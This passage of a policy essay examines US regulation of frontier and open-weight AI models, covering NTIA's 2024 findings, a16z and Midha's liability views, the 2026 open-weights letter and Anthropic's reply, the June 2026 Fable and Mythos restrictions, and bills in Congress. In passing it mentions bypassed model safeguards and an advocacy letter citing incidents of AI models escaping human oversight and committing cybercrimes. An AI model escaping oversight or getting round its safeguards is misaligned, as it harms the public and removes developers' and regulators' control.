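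The test has two weaknesses as a basis for policy. First, a lack of evidence that a model adds risk does not show that the risk is low. Second, the baseline moves, because each release adds to what attackers already have. A series of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, could therefore pass one at a time while the total risk grew substantially.

### NTIA's decision to wait

In July 2024, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* adopted a stricter form of the test. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if open weights increased it compared with closed models, if it was greater than the risk from smaller models and non-AI technology, and if future releases would add to what existing open models made possible. NTIA added that the existence of unsafe open models did not make it wise to release another.

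NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It found that no model then available, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet. Anyone building such a weapon would also need materials, laboratory equipment and expertise. The added risk of cyberattacks was unclear. NTIA thought that open models might help most with phishing in the near term, but attackers already had free tools and might not change their methods. It also argued that a ban would cut off research into how dangerous the models were.

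NTIA instead recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. Officials would test leading closed models for early signs of what open ones would soon be able to do, and track the "policymaking runway," the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and its arrival in an open one. If the risks clearly outweighed the benefits, the government could confine a model to hosted access or require a license before release. NTIA warned that such measures would impose substantial burdens and should require significant evidence. It agreed with Midha that the government should not restrict open models in 2024, but rejected his principle that it should never regulate the model itself.

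This plan depends on getting evidence in time. NTIA acknowledged that proof of danger might appear only after developers had released the weights, when a restriction would do little good. It also found that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. The reporting rule that Commerce proposed two months later would have supplied some of the missing information, but it never took effect.

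NTIA also had to work with the order's cutoff of tens of billions of parameters, which is a poor guide to a model's ability. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 8 billion parameters, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. Many image and video generators also fell below the cutoff, so it could exclude models that people use to make nonconsensual sexual images, one of the few harms for which the Stanford group saw a considerable marginal risk.

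### Chinese models and the 2026 letter

By October 2025, Midha was worried that the United States and its allies were losing in open models, though he made an exception for Mistral and a few small American models. *Open-source AI is ‘China’s game right now’* (Nolan, 2025) reported his remarks at a conference in Riyadh. He expected the Trump administration's AI Action Plan to clear the way for a wave of American open-weight models within three to five months, once researchers no longer had to navigate "50 different pieces of legislation."

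Commercial incentives explain China's lead better than regulation does, since no federal law had stopped American labs from publishing their weights. In 2024 Withers predicted that rising costs would lead some developers to keep their best models private, citing Mistral, which had published its earlier flagships but sold online access to Mistral Large. OpenAI had also kept its leading models closed by choice. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history," and in August it released two open-weight models.

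Withers also thought that open models might fall further behind closed ones. But in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivaled those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the news report *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). Such models also appealed on price. An executive quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) said that cheaper models could handle many routine tasks for as little as one-fiftieth of the cost of frontier AI. Some Trump administration officials wanted to limit the use of open models, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and the year before, the Commerce Department had considered blocking access to Chinese companies' software.

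On July 24, Nvidia published an open letter against such limits. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists 25 original signers, including a16z, Mistral and Black Forest Labs. Midha's company AMP was not among them, but it appears in the longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 235 signers by August 2, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

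The signers argued that open models lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks," because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The Mozilla statement's signers conceded less, stressing that proprietary technology has the same problems. But the companies also argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' own, and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They supported testing, with protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms." That standard has the problem NTIA identified, since a harm from open weights may become demonstrable only when it is too late to withdraw them.

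The signatures also complicate a16z's account of who wants restrictions and why. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models, and that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, saw a danger of regulatory capture. OpenAI and Google then signed the letter within days of its publication, according to Masnick's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). The other side also had competitive interests. Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, told Fortune (2026) that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices.

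### Testing every capable model

Anthropic did not sign. In a reply Anthropic published on July 27, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that a ban on their use by American businesses would protect AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals or foreign armies. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, which it could train in secret without ever publishing the weights.

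Amodei proposed tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He agreed with much of the letter but doubted that broad access would always favor defenders. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense would take years even in the best case. The letter's cybersecurity argument does not cover that danger, because software companies can distribute a fix much faster than governments can vaccinate a population.

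Critics thought his proposals would still hold back open models. The Decoder reported objections that chip controls encourage China to build its own industry and that distillation is a legitimate technique. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks dismissed mandatory testing as "a DMV for AI," comparing it to the state offices that license drivers, and predicted long queues for approval.

A rule that applied equally to open and closed models could still affect them differently. A closed model might pass because its owner filters dangerous requests and monitors users. If officials tested an open model with its safeguards in place, they would underestimate what a user could do after removing them. If they removed the safeguards first, more open models would fail. This would reflect a difference in risk, but it would also restrict open release even though no law singled it out. Better ways to build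 safeguards into the weights would reduce this conflict between safety and open release, and Amodei pointed to early research on training methods that might do so.

Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global, including China, to work. Without China, an American rule would do little about dangerous models that Chinese labs had already published, and withholding an equally capable American model would prevent little additional harm. This is the strongest practical argument for Midha's position, but it does not apply to an American model far more capable than any whose weights are already public.

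## Should government license frontier models or police their misuse?

Safety testing before release protects people only if someone can act on a bad result. Under a licensing law, a regulator could refuse to allow the release. Midha would not give anyone that power. He wants the law to leave developers alone and punish the people who misuse their models.

### Midha's alternative

In his 2024 interview, Midha called for "zero liability at the model layer." He described AI models as "neutral pieces of technology," no different from databases. He accepted that criminals could use them to attack faster and on a larger scale, but argued that attacks such as phishing and deepfakes were not new. He thought it "highly unlikely" that a model would go rogue and produce weapons of mass destruction. He therefore ranked security, meaning protection against attackers who already exist, above safety, which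 he associated with science fiction. He wanted the government to invest in defensive AI and equip the military and law enforcement with it. He argued that rules that slowed American developers would also delay those defenses while rival countries kept working.

Midha also called SB 1047 "blatant regulatory capture." He reasoned that large companies had the lawyers and lobbyists to influence how officials defined its terms, while startups would face costs they could not afford and would move elsewhere. But Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, which fits this account poorly. A law can still favor companies that opposed it if they can afford to comply and their competitors cannot. That would be a side effect, though, because capture requires established firms to have shaped the law.

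Zero liability would also go much further than defeating SB 1047, because a developer would owe nothing even if it had ignored alarming test results or left its weights unguarded. Midha's carmaker analogy covers only cars that drivers have altered, but carmakers do have to pay for accidents caused by defective brakes. The amended SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care, so a crime committed with a model would not by itself have made the developer liable.

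Since then, Midha has given government a larger role, though not as a licensor of models. In *Sovereign AI*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he argued for a "Marshall Plan for AI," under which other countries would control their own models and rely on American chips. He also said that national leaders see models as "cultural infrastructure" that carries values from its training. That is hard to reconcile with calling models neutral, though a country worried about foreign values could train its own model without requiring licenses for anyone else's. That August, in *The State of American AI Policy*, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) welcomed the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as a change from executive orders that had "chilled innovation."

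In 2026 he said in Latent Space's *The Professor of Outputmaxxing* that careless builders of data centers should expect audits and investigations. He also liked a proposal to add 50 cents to a $4 hourly price for computing and give the money to the towns that host the machines. He may have softened a little since 2024, when he wanted the law to leave infrastructure alone. But he predicted scrutiny without asking for it, and he was talking about power supplies and permits. His 2024 interview remains his clearest statement on liability for models.

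### a16z's federal program

About two weeks after Midha's interview, the firm's founders published a political manifesto, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). They called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups, or Little Tech, and promised to support politicians who helped startups and oppose those who did not, regardless of party. They warned that dominant companies would use their influence to obtain laws that newcomers could not survive, and complained that regulatory agencies were getting approval to treat AI as harshly as blockchain. They also attacked a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains, which they said would kill startups and the venture capital industry.

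Critics doubt that the agenda is mainly about small companies. Techdirt accused a16z of using them as a shield for its own politics, and pointed out that the firm has invested in OpenAI. In a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, a podcast from September 2025, Matt Perault argued that because the firm's funds run for ten years, products that cheat or harm people would hurt its returns. Collin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, agreed, but conceded that he can sound as if he is "pitching my book" when he tells lawmakers that the firm's interests match the country's. A long investment horizon gives the firm a reason to care whether customers trust AI, but much less reason to care about a disaster that hurts people outside the market if the fund would not have to pay for the damage.

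*a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), submitted to the White House in March 2025, argued that no law dictates how to build a computer, but the law does forbid using one to hurt people. It recommended that the government treat AI the same way, by enforcing existing laws on fraud, consumer protection, civil rights and competition, and by filling any gaps. The comparison with computers suits this argument, but governments do set rules for building aircraft and making medicines, because a defect can kill people even if no one misuses the product.

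Perault and McCune preferred to compare licensing with nuclear regulation. Perault recalled that officials and companies had once proposed a license to build frontier AI and an international regime modeled on nuclear regulation. McCune said that nuclear policy had produced only two or three new American plants in 50 years, which nobody had intended, and that treating AI the same way would have deprived the country of medical advances and given China the lead. The small number of plants shows that an industry can barely grow under a licensing agency, but not how much of the decline the agency caused, since construction costs and accidents also turned investors and voters against nuclear power.

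Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, draws the opposite lesson from that history. In *Why is the question no longer whether government regulates AI but how?* (Calvin, 2026), he worried that an unregulated industry would suffer its own Chernobyl or Three Mile Island, after which the public would tolerate very little risk. On that view, moderate rules now are a way to avoid severe ones later. Aviation is also a counterexample to McCune's fear, since regulators approve each aircraft design before it carries passengers, yet the industry has grown enormously.

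a16z's fullest program is a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which The Daily Upside placed in the week after President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. It has nine pillars. The first five cover punishment for harmful uses, protection of children, catastrophic security risks, transparency about models, and the division of power between Washington and the states. The other four call for spending on workers and education, on infrastructure and on research, and for wider use of AI in government.

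The firm does accept some duties on AI companies. Services would have to keep out children under 13 unless a parent consented, give parents controls over teenagers' use, and have procedures for users who talk about suicide. Developers of more powerful base models would disclose who built each model, its release date, the period its training data covers, its intended uses, the languages it supports, and its terms of use. Customers could use these facts to choose a product, but an official could learn almost nothing from them about whether the model could help someone make a weapon. To assess such dangers, a16z suggests that a government office measure dangerous capabilities, including the ability to evade human control, but the roadmap gives that office no power to stop a release.

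a16z's position on liability is softer than Midha's. It would let states keep hearing claims for damages, and it wants judges in negligence cases to consider whether a defendant took good-faith precautions suited to its size. A judge could not do that if developers had no liability at all.

### What compliance costs a startup

The firm's objection to heavier duties depends on their cost, and there is little evidence about that cost. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that some startups have no lawyer on staff, and Perault said that many companies a16z has invested in lack a general counsel or a head of policy. A cost that is the same for every company will therefore burden the smallest most.

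Biden's reporting rule might have taken each company 333 hours a year, or roughly 3 percent of the working time of a five-person startup and 0.003 percent of that of a company with 5,000 employees. But a five-person startup was unlikely to train a model large enough for the rule to cover. A burden that doesn't shrink with company size is a good reason to exempt small developers, but a weaker reason to exempt everyone.

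In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) complained that judges who must weigh the costs and benefits of state AI laws almost never have the data to do it well. The same lack of data makes it hard to check a16z's own claims about how compliance would affect startups.

### The case for acting before release

Punishment comes after the damage, and some damage is permanent. A prison sentence for someone who released an engineered virus would not bring back its victims. The offender also could not compensate them, because the losses would far exceed anything an individual or a small company owns. The threat of punishment may also fail to deter attackers. a16z predicts in its own roadmap that AI will let more governments, criminal organizations and lone attackers carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. Many of them are beyond the reach of American prosecutors.

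The developer is much better able to prevent such harm than, for example, a patient in a hospital whose computers have failed. It can test a model for dangerous abilities, strengthen the safeguards, protect the weights from theft or delay the release. But a developer racing competitors has reasons to interpret doubtful test results generously, so licensing adds a check by someone who does not profit from the release.

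A law against misuse also applies only when someone has misused the model. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Senate leaders with a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute. The letter cited recent incidents in which AI models had escaped human oversight and even committed cybercrimes. If a model does this during a company's own tests, there is no malicious user to prosecute. Such incidents are far less serious than the weapons of mass destruction Midha had in mind, but they make his dismissal of rogue models much less convincing than it was in 2024.

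a16z answers that AI creates no "net-new incremental risk" in cybersecurity, because it strengthens defenders as well as attackers. That does not follow. If both sides improve, the outcome still depends on who can act faster and how many targets remain unprotected. The firm's claim also fits poorly with its own proposal that the government should measure these risks before deciding what to do about them.

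Still, approval before release has serious drawbacks. A test can miss an ability that users later discover. Delay keeps a model from defenders as well as attackers. Officials are likely to be too cautious, since the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but will rarely notice a benefit they postponed. And if a license depends on the regulator's goodwill, companies have a reason to please whoever is in office.

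### The restrictions of June 2026

The Trump administration tested several of these arguments when it withdrew two frontier models and delayed another without an AI licensing law. Officially, cooperation was voluntary. Executive Order 14409, issued in early June, told agencies to create a framework under which companies could offer the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release, Fortune (2026) reported. The order said it did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement," according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

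On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Harvard Law Review explained that the department had used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a license under export rules. It remains unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a prompt from a foreigner.

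Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, who had recently left his job as White House AI czar, defended the order in a post quoted in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026). He argued that Fable was Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails failed, Mythos's hacking abilities would reach people who should not have them. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government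 standoff* that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by July 1.

In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Only 20 partners would get access at first, and Sam Altman told employees that officials were approving them "customer by customer," Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI complied, but in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* it objected to making this process the long-term default, saying it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. By July 8 the administration had cleared a broad launch.

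The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the result de facto licensing. OpenAI had formally agreed to a request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The administration then finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that such secrecy conflicts with the rule of law. House members from both parties asked whether Anthropic's rivals should expect similar treatment (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*).

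These events support a16z's fear of official discretion. Officials published no standard and held no hearing before they withdrew a product used by millions of people. Techdirt reported concerns that the secret framework would favor large companies, since small startups could not find out what the government expected. That is close to the harm the Little Tech agenda predicted, but it came from an administration that the firm's founders had supported. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* called Trump's controls "a much dumber and much worse version" of what the founders had accused Biden of planning.

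The same events also strengthen the case for a statute. Officials already had broad powers under export law and could use them whether or not Congress licensed AI. Midha's principle would have protected Anthropic only if Congress had also limited those older powers. LawAI, a legal research group, criticized the government for relying on authorities that were not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process, and it urged Congress to legislate. Engine, a group that represents startups, also asked for consistent federal rules in *Predicable, consistent policy and open source key to startup competitiveness*, because startups need to know that the models they build on will remain available.

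Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair statutory process. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Such procedures would help only if the standard for blocking a model were also sensible. Anthropic warned that if one narrow way around a model's safeguards justified a recall, nobody could release a new frontier model.

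### Proposals in Congress

So far, states have not required licenses for frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier model laws that center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The main bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require large frontier developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). ARI objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would override state safeguards and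 gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Trahan's later revision would leave stronger state laws in place and let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). ARI's coalition had asked for binding standards written by the government instead of the companies, and for mandatory independent evaluation.

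Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A court hearing would have addressed the main complaint about the June order, but officials might be unable to prove that a catastrophe was imminent until the model was already in use. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was. Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft.

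Sacks attacked the draft from the other side. The draft would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, and he predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Midha had made the same argument against a threshold ten times higher, and it has more force against this one.

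a16z had already explained how it judges such bills in a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, a conversation apparently recorded in the spring of 2026. Perault said that the firm hears "licensing" in any rule that forbids a release until a model reaches a required score on a government benchmark. He applied nearly the same label to voluntary certification that rewards a company with protection from lawsuits, because a startup that could not afford the process would have to compete without that protection. McCune objected to letting the ten largest labs write benchmarks for a regulator to approve, since they could write them to exclude newcomers. By these standards, the firm would probably count the blocking power in the revised FRONTIER Act as a form of licensing, and Perault had separately criticized mandatory audits as paperwork that burdens startups.

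Perault was open to a system of many affordable benchmarks whose results would guide customers and government buyers. Having many benchmarks would reduce the risk of a few companies controlling a single test. But if a developer released a model that had failed every benchmark, customers' refusal to buy it would not stop an attacker from using it.
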